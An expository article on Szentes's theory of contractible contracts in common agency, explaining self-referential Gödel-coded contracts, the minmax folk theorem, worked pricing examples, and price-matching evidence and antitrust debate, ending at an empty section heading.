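# Szentes's contractible contracts: commitments that depend on rivals' commitments

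## How can a contract depend on a rival's contract?

A contractible contract is a contract whose terms may depend on the text of other parties' contracts. In *Contractible contracts in common agency problems* (2015), Balázs Szentes, then an economist at the London School of Economics, studied what competing parties, such as firms that sell to the same customers, can achieve with such contracts. An ordinary contract depends only on what the customer reports, not on rivals' contracts. Szentes found that, roughly, contractible contracts can support any outcome that ordinary contracts could produce, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. For sellers, these outcomes include the prices a cartel would charge, even if they meet the customer only once.

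The article belongs to the theory of common agency, which studies situations where several principals deal with the same agent or agents. A principal, such as a firm that sets a price, offers a contract and takes an action. An agent, such as a customer who knows what a product is worth to her, has private information, called her type, and sends messages to the principals. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) gives everyday examples, such as a broker who markets goods for several manufacturers with conflicting interests, or a company taxed by both a state government and the federal government. In their model the agent takes the decisive action and the principals pay according to the result, whereas Szentes's principals take the actions themselves and the agents report to them. Szentes studies the allocation, the rule that determines which actions the principals take for each combination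 of agents' types.

Firms and governments already make commitments that depend on what others do or promise. Price matching is the best-known case. Under its *Price Match Guarantee*, effective January 2026, the American electronics chain Best Buy matches certain competitors' current prices on identical new products, except from the Thursday before Thanksgiving to the Monday after. Trade agreements work similarly, with one country lowering its tariffs on the condition that its partner does the same. In the preamble to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the signatories said they aimed to cut tariffs through "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements". In September 2026, the United States and China each released a list of about $30 billion worth of goods for tariff cuts, according to AP's *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026).

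Tax law comes closest to what Szentes has in mind, because one state's rule can depend on another state's rule, whereas Best Buy's promise depends on a rival's price. Under the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *PA/NJ Reciprocal Income Tax Agreement*, New Jersey does not tax the wages of Pennsylvanians who work there, and Pennsylvania does the same for New Jersey residents. The Code of Virginia, in *Special cases in which nonresident need not file Virginia return*, exempts a daily commuter from filing in Virginia only if, among other things, the laws of the commuter's home state "accord like treatment" to Virginians who commute the other way.

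A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A folk theorem is a result that every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least their minmax value. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player best-responds to their punishment. The name "folk theorem" comes from a result about repeated games that game theorists knew in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

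### Promises that contradict each other

Conditional promises can easily fail to determine a single outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Promises to match a rival can instead allow more than one outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players promise to copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their promises.

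Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, a paper on games without agents, find the same ambiguity in price matching. Suppose firm A commits to charging a high price if firm B does, and a price equal to cost otherwise. If B charges the high price unconditionally, A does better to drop its contract and undercut B. So B has to make its own high price conditional on A's behaviour. But if B copies A's contract, the two contracts are consistent with both firms charging the high price and with both charging a price equal to cost, so they don't determine which price the firms have promised.

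Kalai and colleagues argue that the promise refers to the wrong thing. An advertisement should set a price for every possible advertisement by the rival, not for every price the rival might charge. The rival's advertisement exists before any price does, so the instruction always has something definite to apply to.

That removes the contradictions, but it leaves open how to word a reciprocal contract. In Peters and Szentes's tax example, State A wants to exempt State B's residents if B exempts A's. An unconditional exemption by B would not work, because A could then tax B's residents and lose nothing. B's exemption therefore has to depend on A's law, which itself depends on B's. Written out in full, A's law exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state that does the same, and so on in an infinite regress. A shorter version defines a "reciprocal contract" as one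 that grants the exemption if the other state offers a reciprocal contract, but this definition contains the term it defines.

Peters and Szentes prefer to fix a general language, let the parties write any contract they like in it, and prove that reciprocal contracts are among those they can write. A modeller could instead declare that a reciprocal contract exists and add it to the list of permitted ones, but Peters and Szentes reasonably find this unsatisfactory. It comes close to assuming the result, and the list needs a new entry for every new situation, such as one in which A should exempt fully and B only partly.

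### Two firms and one customer

Szentes introduces the method with a small example. Two firms each produce a good at no cost, and a single customer wants one unit from one of them. The customer is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the customer knows which. The goods are worth the following amounts to each type:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's good | 9 | 8.5 |
| Firm 2's good | 8.5 | 9 |

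Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

Suppose first that the firms only name prices. If both charge 3, each sells to the type that prefers its good and expects a profit of 1.5. A firm that cuts its price to 2 wins both types, because saving 1 outweighs a difference of 0.5 in value, and it earns 2 for certain. So 3 is not an equilibrium price, and for the same reason neither is any higher common price at which the customer would buy. At 10 nobody buys, so either firm gains by cutting its price. At a common price of 2, each firm expects 1. Dropping to 1 wins both types but still earns only 1, and raising the price to 3 loses the customer, so neither firm gains by changing its price. Common prices of 1 and 0 are also equilibria.

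Unequal prices are never an equilibrium. The firm with the higher price sells nothing and would gain by matching its rival's price, unless that price is 0, in which case the rival would gain by charging more. So under competition, the firms' joint profit is at most 2.

If the firms could set prices jointly, they would both charge 9. Each type would buy the good it prefers for what that good is worth to it, and the joint profit would be 9, or an expected 4.5 for each firm. The example assumes that the customer buys when indifferent between buying and not buying. Ordinary competition cannot sustain this price, since a firm that cuts its price from 9 to 8 attracts both types and earns 8.

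Now let the firms write contractible contracts. They submit them simultaneously, the contracts become public, the customer sends each firm a message, and then the customer buys or does not. Call the two contracts C1 and C2. C1 sets Firm 1's price as follows:

- 9 if Firm 2's contract is C2 and the customer reports type A;
- 10 if Firm 2's contract is C2 and the customer reports anything else;
- 0 if Firm 2's contract is any text other than C2.

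C2 is the mirror image, with C1 in place of C2 and type B in place of type A.

The customer cannot gain by lying, because no combination of reports brings either price below 9, and neither type gets a surplus at a price of 9. A type A customer who tells both firms the truth faces a price of 9 at Firm 1 and 10 at Firm 2, and buys from Firm 1.

The firms have nothing to gain by submitting a different contract either. If Firm 1 does so, Firm 2's price falls to 0. A type A customer, who prefers Firm 1's good, then gets a surplus of 8.5 from Firm 2's good but only 8 from Firm 1's at its lowest positive price, 1. Even this customer therefore buys from Firm 2, and Firm 1 earns nothing instead of an expected 4.5. With finer prices than whole numbers, Firm 1 could sell to type A at just under 0.5, but its expected profit would be just under 0.25, still far below 4.5.

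So C1 and C2 form an equilibrium with cartel prices, if they exist. Their existence is not obvious, because each contract has to identify the other. If each did so by quoting the other in full, each would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

### Writing the two contracts

Szentes's solution comes from mathematical logic. A contract is a text, a finite string of symbols. Logicians can give every text a unique whole number, its Gödel code, so that arithmetic can refer to texts. A contract then becomes an arithmetic function that takes the codes of the rival's contract and the customer's message and returns a price.

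Szentes admits every contract that is definable, meaning that a statement of first-order arithmetic can express it. First-order arithmetic is the formal language of whole numbers, with addition, multiplication, logical connectives and phrases such as "for every number". For example, the rule that permits either x or x + 1 for each number x is definable, because the statement "y = x or y = x + 1" is true of exactly the pairs (x, y) that the rule permits. Szentes argues in the 2009 draft of *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* that using arithmetic adds no restriction, since any precise instruction about texts has a counterpart about their codes.

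Coding contracts as numbers does not by itself remove the circularity. Suppose that Firm 1's contract refers to Firm 2's by its code n₂, and Firm 2's contract refers to Firm 1's by its code n₁. Then n₁ must be the code of a text that contains n₂, and n₂ the code of a text that contains n₁. Correcting one number changes the text it appears in, and therefore that text's code, which makes the other number wrong. Peters and Szentes point out that the simpler problem of writing a contract that directly mentions its own code has no solution in general.

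What works is to give each contract a recipe for producing the rival's text:

1. Choose a coding, so that every text has a number and every number leads back to its text.
2. Write a template for each firm, with blanks x and y for code numbers. Firm 1's template reads: "Take the text with code y, put x and y in its blanks, and compute the code of the result. If Firm 2's contract has that code, charge 9 to a customer who reports A and 10 to any other. If it does not, charge 0." Firm 2's template begins "Take the text with code x", tests Firm 1's contract, and has B where the other has A.
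3. Compute the codes of the two templates. Call them γ₁ and γ₂. The templates are not yet contracts, but they are texts, so they have codes.
4. In both templates, put γ₁ for x and γ₂ for y. No blanks remain, and the results are C1 and C2.

In symbols, let [t] be the code of a text t, and let ⟨n⟩(γ₁, γ₂) be the text with code n after γ₁ and γ₂ have gone into its blanks. If Firm 2's contract is c and the customer's message is m, then C1 sets this price:

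```
 9   if [c] = [⟨γ₂⟩(γ₁, γ₂)]  and  m = A
10   if [c] = [⟨γ₂⟩(γ₁, γ₂)]  and  m ≠ A
 0   otherwise
```

The text with code γ₂ is Firm 2's template. Putting γ₁ and γ₂ in its blanks gives C2, because step 4 produced C2 that way. The code on the right-hand side is therefore the code of C2, so C1 tests whether Firm 2 has submitted C2. Likewise, C2 tests whether Firm 1 has submitted C1. Each contract is finite because it contains two numbers and a procedure for assembling the rival's text from them, rather than the text itself.

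C1 contains the codes of the templates rather than the code of C2. The templates are fixed before anyone fills in a blank, so the contracts can depend on each other without an infinite regress. When both parties should behave alike, a single template with one blank is enough. Peters and Szentes use one in the prisoner's dilemma to produce a contract that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else, much as a program can compare its own source code with a rival's. Both versions require an exact match, so a contract that would lead to the same prices but is worded differently has a different code and triggers the punishment.

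### Why one encounter is enough

Cartels usually depend on repeated dealing. Suppose the two firms met a new customer every month, and after any price cut they competed at a price of 2 forever. Keeping to a price of 9 earns each firm 4.5 a month. Cheating earns 8 once and 1 a month from then on. A firm will keep to 9 only if it gives next month's profit at least half the weight of this month's. With a single customer there is no next month, so the threat of low prices later cannot deter cheating.

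With contractible contracts, the punishment comes before a cheating firm can profit, so the firms don't need to be patient. A firm's contract determines its price, so a firm that means to cheat has to submit a different contract. That contract becomes public before the customer reports anything and before any price takes effect, and the rival's contract already specifies the response. The rival's price is therefore 0 by the time the customer chooses, and the cheating firm never collects the 8.

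The threat must also be credible. Suppose Firm 1 submits a contract with a flat price of 8. If Firm 2 were free to choose, it would charge 7, win both types and earn 7, but C2 requires it to charge 0 and earn nothing. If Firm 2 had merely announced that it would respond with a price of 0, Firm 1 could have ignored the announcement, because Firm 2 would give up 7 by acting on it. A binding contract removes that choice in advance, and if both firms submit the cartel contracts, neither has to charge 0.

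Kalai and colleagues trace the idea that players can profit from restricting their own choices to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. They conclude that players with a rich enough set of voluntary commitments can escape conflicts like the prisoner's dilemma without repeating the game. The cartel outcome is still only one of several possible outcomes. If each firm's contract sets a price of 2 regardless of the other's contract, neither firm can gain by changing its own, and the competitive outcome persists. The cartel contracts also require an authority, such as a court, that will hold a firm to a price of 0 when it would much rather charge 7.

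## Which outcomes can these contracts support?

The cartel price of 9 is one outcome that contractible contracts can support. Szentes's main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for these contracts to support an outcome, for any finite number of principals, agents, actions and types.

The game has three stages. The principals simultaneously offer contracts, which become public. Each agent then sends each principal a private message. Finally, the principals simultaneously take actions permitted by their contracts. A contract specifies which actions the principal may take, given everyone's contracts and an agent's message. A complete contract always permits exactly one action, while an incomplete contract permits several after at least some messages, and the principal chooses among them in the final stage.

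In equilibrium, agents and principals must act in their own interest after every set of contracts, including unexpected ones. A principal will therefore carry out a punishment only if its contract forces it to or if doing so is in its own interest.

### The two conditions

An allocation can be an equilibrium if and only if it is subgame-implementable and gives each principal an expected payoff of at least that principal's minmax value (Szentes, Theorem 1).

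An allocation is subgame-implementable if there are ordinary contracts after which self-interested messages and actions produce it, whether or not the principals would want to offer those contracts. Any allocation that contractible contracts support must meet this condition. Once all the contracts have been offered, every reference to another contract has a definite value, so each contract reduces to a rule from messages to permitted actions, which is an ordinary contract. Contractible contracts therefore cannot extract information from agents that ordinary contracts could not, and only change what the principals are willing to offer.

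Agents limit which allocations are subgame-implementable because they can lie and, since their messages are private, can tell different principals different things. An allocation is strongly incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting her type, even by reporting different types to different principals. Szentes's Example 1 shows why ordinary incentive compatibility, which only requires that no agent gain by telling every principal the same lie, is too weak. Two principals each choose between actions a₁ and a₂. The single agent, who is of type 1 or type 2, gets 1 if the principals choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. Suppose the allocation has both principals take a₁ for type 1 and a₂ for type 2. If the agent reports the same type to both, she gets 0 whether or not the report is true, so she has no reason to lie. But if she reports type 1 to one principal and type 2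 to the other, their actions differ and she gets 1. The allocation is therefore incentive compatible but not strongly so, and no contracts of either kind can support it.

Subgame-implementability requires only strong incentive compatibility when there is a single agent. It requires more when there are several, because in Szentes's model a principal has a separate contract with each agent, and each contract responds only to that agent's message. If the principal's action towards one agent should depend on another agent's report, the contract with the first agent has to leave the choice to the principal, who must then be willing to make the intended choice given what it has learned.

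The minmax value needs more care than in an ordinary game, since the principals choose contracts first and actions later. Write dⱼ for Principal j's ordinary contract, d₋ⱼ for the other principals' ordinary contracts, and e for an equilibrium in the messages and actions that follow. Principal j's minmax value is

```
vⱼ  =  min    max    min    E[uⱼ]
       d₋ⱼ    dⱼ      e
```

where E[uⱼ] is its expected payoff. In words, the other principals choose the ordinary contracts that will hurt Principal j most. Principal j answers with the ordinary contract that serves it best against theirs. If several equilibria can follow, the players end up in the one that is worst for Principal j.

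In many markets the formula reduces to a single number. Szentes shows that if a principal can always secure some payoff by staying out, and the others can always hold it to that payoff, then that payoff is its minmax value. For the two firms with one customer, the value is 0, which is what a firm earns when its rival charges 0, so the contracts can support both the cartel outcome and the competitive outcome. They can also support a very lopsided outcome in which Firm 1 charges 8 and sells to both types, while Firm 2 charges 10 and sells nothing.

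Szentes generalises the cartel contracts to show that the two conditions are sufficient. Each principal's contract checks the others' texts in the same self-referential way. If all are as expected, it acts as the ordinary contract that produces the allocation. If exactly one principal has submitted something else, the others' contracts become the ordinary contracts that hold that principal to its minmax value. If two or more have deviated, the remaining contracts act as they would if nobody had, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator. In a cartel of five built this way, two firms could leave together without being punished.

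### Two games without private information

Theorem 3 covers the case in which everyone knows everyone's type. An outcome can then be an equilibrium if and only if each principal gets at least

```
min over the others' actions  of  max over its own actions  of  its payoff
```

A principal can always submit a contract that leaves all its actions open and then choose its best response at the end. The lowest payoff the others can force on it is therefore what it gets from its best response when they commit to the harshest actions. The number of agents and their preferences don't affect this minimum.

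Take the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response earns 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so defection is the harsher punishment and each player's minmax value is 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each exactly 1, so both outcomes meet the requirement that no player get less than their minmax value. If one player cooperates while the other defects, the cooperator gets 0. This outcome fails because the cooperator could have secured 1 by submitting a contract that always defects.

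In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 to Player 2 if they differ. A player who knows which side the opponent has committed to can always win, so each player's minmax value is 1. They can't both get 1, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so none of the four outcomes passes.

This result holds only if the players cannot randomise. If they can toss coins, a player who chooses heads half the time holds the other to an average of 0. Both minmax values then fall to 0, and the outcome in which both toss fair coins passes the minmax test. Szentes allows only pure strategies, meaning choices without randomisation, to keep the notation simple.

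Matching pennies also shows why it matters who has to commit first. A player's maxmin value is the highest payoff the player can guarantee by committing first, when the opponent can adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, the same as the minmax value. In matching pennies without coin tosses it is −1, because an opponent who knows the player's choice always wins.

### Why the punishment need not fit the deviation

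Szentes's Proposition 1 shows that the punishers cannot always adapt to the deviator and push it down to its maxmin value, even though a contract can respond to the exact text of a rival's contract. Whatever contracts the other principals have written, there is a fixed set of ordinary contracts for them that the deviator can rely on. For any ordinary contract it wants for itself, the deviator can write a contract that gives it that one and leaves the others with exactly the fixed set, or that at least creates an equivalent situation. It can therefore choose its best response to a fixed punishment, which is the order of moves in the minmax formula.

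The argument is simplest with two principals and no agents. Suppose that Principal 2's contract always settles on a single action. Principal 1 can submit a contract that computes what Principal 2's contract prescribes against it and takes the best response. Principal 1's contract can refer to its own text by using a template with one blank. Since Principal 2's contract must prescribe some action against the finished text, Principal 1 best-responds to that action and gets at least its minmax value.

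Principal 2 cannot use the same trick. In matching pennies, it would need a contract that always chooses the opposite of what Principal 1's contract prescribes. But Principal 1's contract matches whatever Principal 2's contract prescribes, so the two choices would have to be both equal and different. A definable contract prescribes a definite choice for every text, so the contract Principal 2 needs cannot be definable. Principal 2 can write a contract that responds differently to as many particular texts as it likes, but not one that chooses the opposite of what every possible contract of Principal 1's prescribes.

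Proposition 1 needs slightly more than this, because a deviator may want to commit itself to something other than an immediate best response, for instance to influence what an agent reports. Without agents, an ordinary contract is just the set of actions that a principal leaves open. The claim is that some set d₂ for Principal 2 can go together with every set d₁ that Principal 1 might want for itself. The proof is by contradiction:

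1. Suppose there is no such d₂. Then for every d₂ there is some set for Principal 1, call it f(d₂), that no contract of Principal 1's can produce together with d₂.
2. There are only finitely many sets of actions, so f is a finite table that Principal 1 can copy into a contract.
3. Principal 1 submits a contract with the instruction: "Work out which set Principal 2's contract leaves open against this very text, call it d₂, and leave open f(d₂)."
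4. The result is f(d₂) for Principal 1 and d₂ for Principal 2, a combination that step 1 declared impossible.

With agents, there are infinitely many ordinary contracts because there are infinitely many possible messages. Szentes handles this by grouping contracts that give the players the same options, which leaves finitely many groups. The argument depends on definability, and it fails for computer programs because two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

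Szentes states the result more strongly in the introduction, writing that punishments can depend only on the deviator's identity and not on its contract. Strictly, a contract may treat a flat price of 8 differently from a flat price of 7, but the punishers gain nothing by this over a uniform punishment. Some later summaries give the opposite impression. Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, describes Szentes's punishment as "directly conditional on a deviator's publicly observable contract". That is accurate about what triggers the punishment, but a reader could think the punishment has to be tailored to the deviation.

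### Why a principal may need to keep its options open

Proposition 1 is about contracts, and an incomplete contract leaves room for a later choice that can depend on the deviation. Szentes's Example 6 shows that a punisher may need this room even when contracts can refer to each other. Principal 1 chooses x or y and always gets 0. Principal 2 chooses a₁, a₂ or s. A single agent is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Each cell gives Principal 2's payoff and then the agent's:

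| | a₁ | a₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, x | 1, 1.1 | −3, 0.1 | 0, −1 |
| Type 1, y | 0, 1 | −3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Type 2, x | −3, 0 | 1, 1.1 | 0, −1 |
| Type 2, y | −3, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

The outcome to support is x and s for both types, which gives Principal 2 a payoff of 0. Principal 1 must therefore ensure that no deviation earns Principal 2 more than 0.

No complete contract can hold Principal 2's payoff below 1. Suppose Principal 1's punishing contract prescribes x after some message. Principal 2 can then let the agent choose between a₁ and a₂. Both types send a message that leads to x, and type 1 chooses a₁ while type 2 chooses a₂. Each type gets her highest possible payoff, 1.1, and Principal 2 earns 1. If no message leads to x, the contract always prescribes y, and Principal 2 earns 1 by committing to s.

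Now suppose Principal 1's punishing contract leaves both x and y open. Principal 1 sees Principal 2's contract before acting. If Principal 2 lets the agent pick between a₁ and a₂, Principal 1 takes y and Principal 2 gets 0. If Principal 2 commits to s, Principal 1 takes x and Principal 2 again gets 0. If Principal 2 commits to a₁ alone, Principal 1 takes x, and Principal 2 gets 1 from one type and −3 from the other, an average of −1. Szentes checks the remaining possibilities and finds that Principal 2 need not get more than 0 in any of them.

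This is consistent with Proposition 1, because Principal 1 uses the same punishing contract in every case and varies only its final choice. Principal 1 must be willing to make that choice, and in this example it is willing only because its own payoff never changes.

Szentes suggests that the value of flexibility may help explain why real contracts are so often incomplete. His examples are adjustable-rate mortgages and employment contracts that leave the bonus to the employer. These are suggestive at best, since he has no evidence that lenders or employers leave these terms open to deter rivals.

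### When agents can report a deviation

Principals can sometimes punish each other without contractible contracts, because an agent who sees all the contracts can report a deviation. Suppose that the players in the prisoner's dilemma above are principals, and that an agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 otherwise. Each principal offers an ordinary contract to cooperate if the agent sends the message "1" and to defect otherwise. The agent sends "1" to both, so both cooperate. If one principal switches to a contract that always defects, the agent does better by getting the other to defect too, which leaves the principal who switched worse off than if both had cooperated.

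This stops working when the agent's interests get in the way. In his 2009 draft, Szentes gives an example with the following payoffs for Principal 1, Principal 2 and the agent:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

The principals want to support a₁ and b₁, but Principal 2 would rather take b₂, and only a₂ would punish it for doing so. If an ordinary contract commits Principal 1 to a₂ after some message, the agent, who prefers a₂, will send that message whether or not Principal 2 has deviated. If the contract allows a₁ after every message, Principal 1 will always take a₁, which it prefers. A contractible contract takes the decision away from both the agent and Principal 1. It prescribes a₁ if Principal 2 has submitted the expected contract and a₂ if not.

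With three or more agents, principals can rely on a majority vote, in which no single agent can change the result by lying. *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents* (Yamashita 2010) proved a folk theorem for such games, under which an incentive-compatible allocation can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives each principal at least a certain threshold payoff. Szentes's draft adapts the idea to show that, with three or more agents, ordinary contracts support everything that contractible contracts do. The draft lets a contract respond to all the agents' messages at once, whereas each contract in the 2015 article responds to only one agent's message and so cannot depend on a majority vote.

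In an unpublished 2009 note, Szentes objected to how low Yamashita's threshold can be. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2022) describes the objection. Two principals play matching pennies, and three agents don't care who wins. Each principal lets one of the agents choose its side. That agent picks tails for Principal 1 and heads for Principal 2, so Principal 1 loses. If Principal 1 offers a different complete contract, the agents can still arrange for the two choices to differ, and Principal 1 loses again. This is an equilibrium by Yamashita's theorem, with Principal 1 at its maxmin value of −1. But it depends on requiring complete contracts. If Principal 1 could leave both sides open and choose after the agents have sent their messages, which Szentes saw no good reason to forbid, it would match Principal 2's side and win.

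The usual reply is that the example depends on ruling out coin tosses. Once principals can randomise, minmax and maxmin are both 0 in matching pennies, and the gap disappears. Han and Xiong (2023), in a later version of the same paper, accept this about the example but show that incomplete contracts still matter. In their own example, two principals each choose 0 or 1, and a single agent has the same payoffs as Principal 1:

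| | Principal 2 chooses 0 | Principal 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
| Principal 1 chooses 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Principal 2 offers a complete ordinary contract, both principals can choose 1 only if some message from the agent leads that contract to 1. Principal 1 can then commit to 0, and the agent sends that message, which gives Principal 1 a payoff of 8 and leaves Principal 2 worse off. If Principal 2 instead leaves both actions open and sees Principal 1's contract before choosing, it will choose 1 when Principal 1 has committed to 1, and 0 when Principal 1 has committed to 0. Principal 1 then gains nothing by deviating, and both get a payoff of 1. Han and Xiong find that complete contracts cannot support this outcome even if the players randomise.

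## Do such contracts hurt customers, and could they be used?

In the two-firm example, cartel prices cost the customer money but wasted nothing, because each type still bought the good it preferred. But a cartel can cause waste when a seller can't tell customers apart, because the seller may set a price that some of them refuse even though they value the good at more than it costs to make. Szentes shows that contractible contracts can bring back this waste in markets where competition would have removed it.

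The result concerns exclusive contracting, in which the agent can sign with only one principal. For example, a worker accepts one job offer, or a buyer buys one unit from one seller. Each offer's terms may still depend on the other principals' contracts. An offer consists of a decision x, such as the quality of a product or the hours of a job, and a transfer p. If an agent of type t accepts an offer from Principal j, she gets V(t, x) − p and Principal j gets Uⱼ(t, x) + p. The other principals get 0, as does an agent who signs nothing.

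In this setting, contractible contracts can support an allocation if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives everyone at least what they would get by staying out (Proposition 2). The main theorem's two conditions reduce to these. Each principal's minmax value is 0, which is what it gets by staying out, because its rivals can always outbid it, if necessary by paying the agent to sign with them. Strong incentive compatibility is equivalent to ordinary incentive compatibility because an agent who reports different types to different principals can still accept only one offer, and she could have had that offer by reporting the same type to every principal.

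### Identical sellers

Now suppose that the sellers are interchangeable, so that each would earn the same from any given offer, whichever type accepts it. With ordinary contracts and at least two sellers, every equilibrium is efficient (Proposition 3). If some type of customer did not get the efficient decision, a seller could offer it at a price that left both the seller and the customer better off. With contractible contracts, there is also an equilibrium with the outcome a monopolist would choose.

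A constructed example, not from Szentes, shows how such contracts can hurt customers. Two sellers make the same good at no cost, and a buyer is equally likely to value one unit at 10 or at 4. A monopolist would charge 10 and sell half the time, because the expected profit is 5, while charging 4 would always sell but earn only 4.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 10 |
| Who buys | Both types | Only the type who values it at 10 |
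| Buyer's expected gain | 7 | 0 |
| Sellers' expected profit | 0 | 5 |
| Total surplus | 7 | 5 |

The missing 2 is the expected loss because, with probability one half, a buyer who values the good at 4 goes without it, even though the good costs nothing to make.

To support the monopoly outcome, Seller 2 submits a contract that charges 10. Seller 1's contract charges 10 if Seller 2 has submitted exactly that contract, and 0 otherwise. In Szentes's model the buyer chooses Seller 1 when two offers are equally good, so Seller 1 earns 5 and Seller 2 earns nothing. Seller 2 can't do better, because any other contract brings Seller 1's price down to 0. But Seller 2 also gains nothing by cooperating, which makes this version of the cartel rather fragile. The result extends to several identical customers, and the sellers could then divide the customers between them so that each seller would lose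 something by cheating.

### The case for a ban

Szentes concludes that the law should prohibit contracting on contracts in such markets. In his model, the ban would not reduce efficiency, since ordinary contracts already produce the efficient outcome. He accepts that competitive equilibria still exist under contractible contracts, but thinks the possibility of collusion is enough to justify the ban.

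The argument depends on the sellers competing for the same customers. In Example 2, Firm 1 and Firm 2 make different goods and each buyer wants only one of them, so each firm has a monopoly over its own customers. A buyer's value for the good is either high or low, and the high value is more than twice the low one. If the values are again 10 and 4, each firm charges 10 and doesn't sell to buyers with the low value.

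Contractible contracts can bring both prices down to the competitive price of 0. Each firm's contract offers any buyer a large payment for signing with it, unless the other firm charges 0. Since a buyer can sign with only one firm, a firm that charged 10 would lose its customers to the other. Szentes calls such behaviour "both unrealistic and absurd". It would be like a bank making its wage offer to a financial analyst depend on what a sports club offers its general manager. It is also doubtful that firms would choose to write these contracts, because they earn nothing in this equilibrium and would both rather write ordinary contracts and charge 10.

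Legislators would also have to define which contracts a ban covers. Szentes writes, in defence of his model, that he sees no natural restriction on texts that would rule out contracts that refer to each other. But legislators may not need such a restriction, because the cartel contracts rely on enforcement and courts could refuse to uphold terms that depend on a rival's contract.

### What happened when shops promised to match prices

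The nearest field evidence comes from shops that promise to match or beat their rivals' prices. Hviid (2015), in *Vertical Agreements Between Suppliers and Retailers That Specify a Relative Price Relationship*, explains how linked prices can soften competition. A firm that cuts its price gains customers until its rivals respond, so it gains less when they respond sooner and more aggressively. An agreement that fixes the response in advance can remove the gain. But price promises could also lower prices by encouraging customers to shop around, or let a shop give discounts to well-informed customers while charging everyone else more.

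Hess and Gerstner (1988), in *Price-Matching Policies*, followed five North Carolina supermarkets over 33 sampled weeks from 1984 to 1986. One chain, which they call Challenger, published a weekly list of over 9,000 products on which it promised to match the prices of a cheap rival, Discount. Hess and Gerstner tracked 79 products on the list and 35 that were not on it. In January 1985 a third chain, Dixie, also began promising to match Discount. Dixie and Discount charged the same price for 3.5% of the listed products in 1984 and 69.5% in 1985. For unlisted products, the share rose only from 24.8% to 41%.

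As prices converged, the listed products became more expensive relative to the unlisted ones. Across the five stores, the price of a basket of listed products was 0.714 times that of a basket of unlisted ones in 1984 and 0.734 times in 1986, a rise of nearly 3%. At Discount, the store the others were matching, the ratio rose from 0.704 to 0.741, or about 5%. One would expect this if Discount had less to gain from low prices once its rivals had promised to copy them.

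The study has weaknesses. It has no data from before Challenger's promise, and closer matching by Challenger went with slightly lower relative prices rather than higher ones. The listed products were mostly packaged brands, while the unlisted ones included a lot of meat, milk, eggs, drinks and store brands. A change in the wholesale cost of either group could have moved the ratio, and Hess and Gerstner had no wholesale prices to check this. Szentes cites the 1991 version as showing that consumers were worse off, but the 1988 paper measured only prices, and the rise was small.

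Other studies suggest that the effect on competition depends on the type of promise. Szentes cites 2004 and 2006 studies by Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer of advertised guarantees and prices in various industries, including car tyres. By his account, they found that promises to match rivals' prices typically soften competition, while promises to beat them do not. Castillejo (1999), in *Issues in UK Food Retail Pricing*, found that the supermarket chain Tesco's "Unbeatable Value" guarantee had no anticompetitive effect and that the prices of the guaranteed products fell.

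The Office of Fair Trading, then the British competition authority, commissioned a review of such promises from the consultancy LEAR in 2012. According to *Lowest Price Guarantees* (Amor, 2012), the review suggested that the promises may soften competition, although most shoppers like them. Amelia Fletcher, the Office's chief economist, said that it would continue to consider enforcement where it found harm to competition.

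Szentes thinks the mixed findings are no reason to hesitate, because his theorem allows for competitive equilibria as well as collusive ones. That is consistent, but it means that no study of a market without collusion could be evidence against his theory. He is also imprecise about price-beating, which he gives as an example of a contract that sets a low price whatever rivals do, even though the price depends on what they charge.

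These promises depend on a rival's price, not on its whole contract. A price-matching promise also lowers the price only to the rival's level, whereas the contracts in the two-firm example lower it to 0. It doesn't sort customers by type using their messages, either. The studies therefore test whether a threatened response deters price cuts, but they don't test the theorem.

Some commercial agreements come a little closer, because they tie one party's terms to a competitor's. Hviid recounts that in 2010 Apple and five large publishers agreed that the publishers would not sell their e-books more cheaply through Amazon, and the European Commission and the US Department of Justice investigated. The same year, the Office of Fair Trading alleged that tobacco manufacturers had agreements with retailers that tied the shelf price of one brand to that of a competing brand. A tribunal overturned the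 Office's decision in 2011 on the facts of the case, not on the economic theory.

Pricing software can produce a similar effect without any promise or agreement. Robbiano's *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* describes a line of theory in which price guarantees are implicit threats to punish firms that undercut a cartel. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes can carry out such a threat without anyone advertising it, and by Hviid's reasoning, the faster the response, the less a firm gains by cutting its price. But a program that reacts only to posted prices can't respond differently depending on why a rival changed its price. It also isn't binding, because its owner can reprogram it at any time.

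### Can sellers see each other's contracts?

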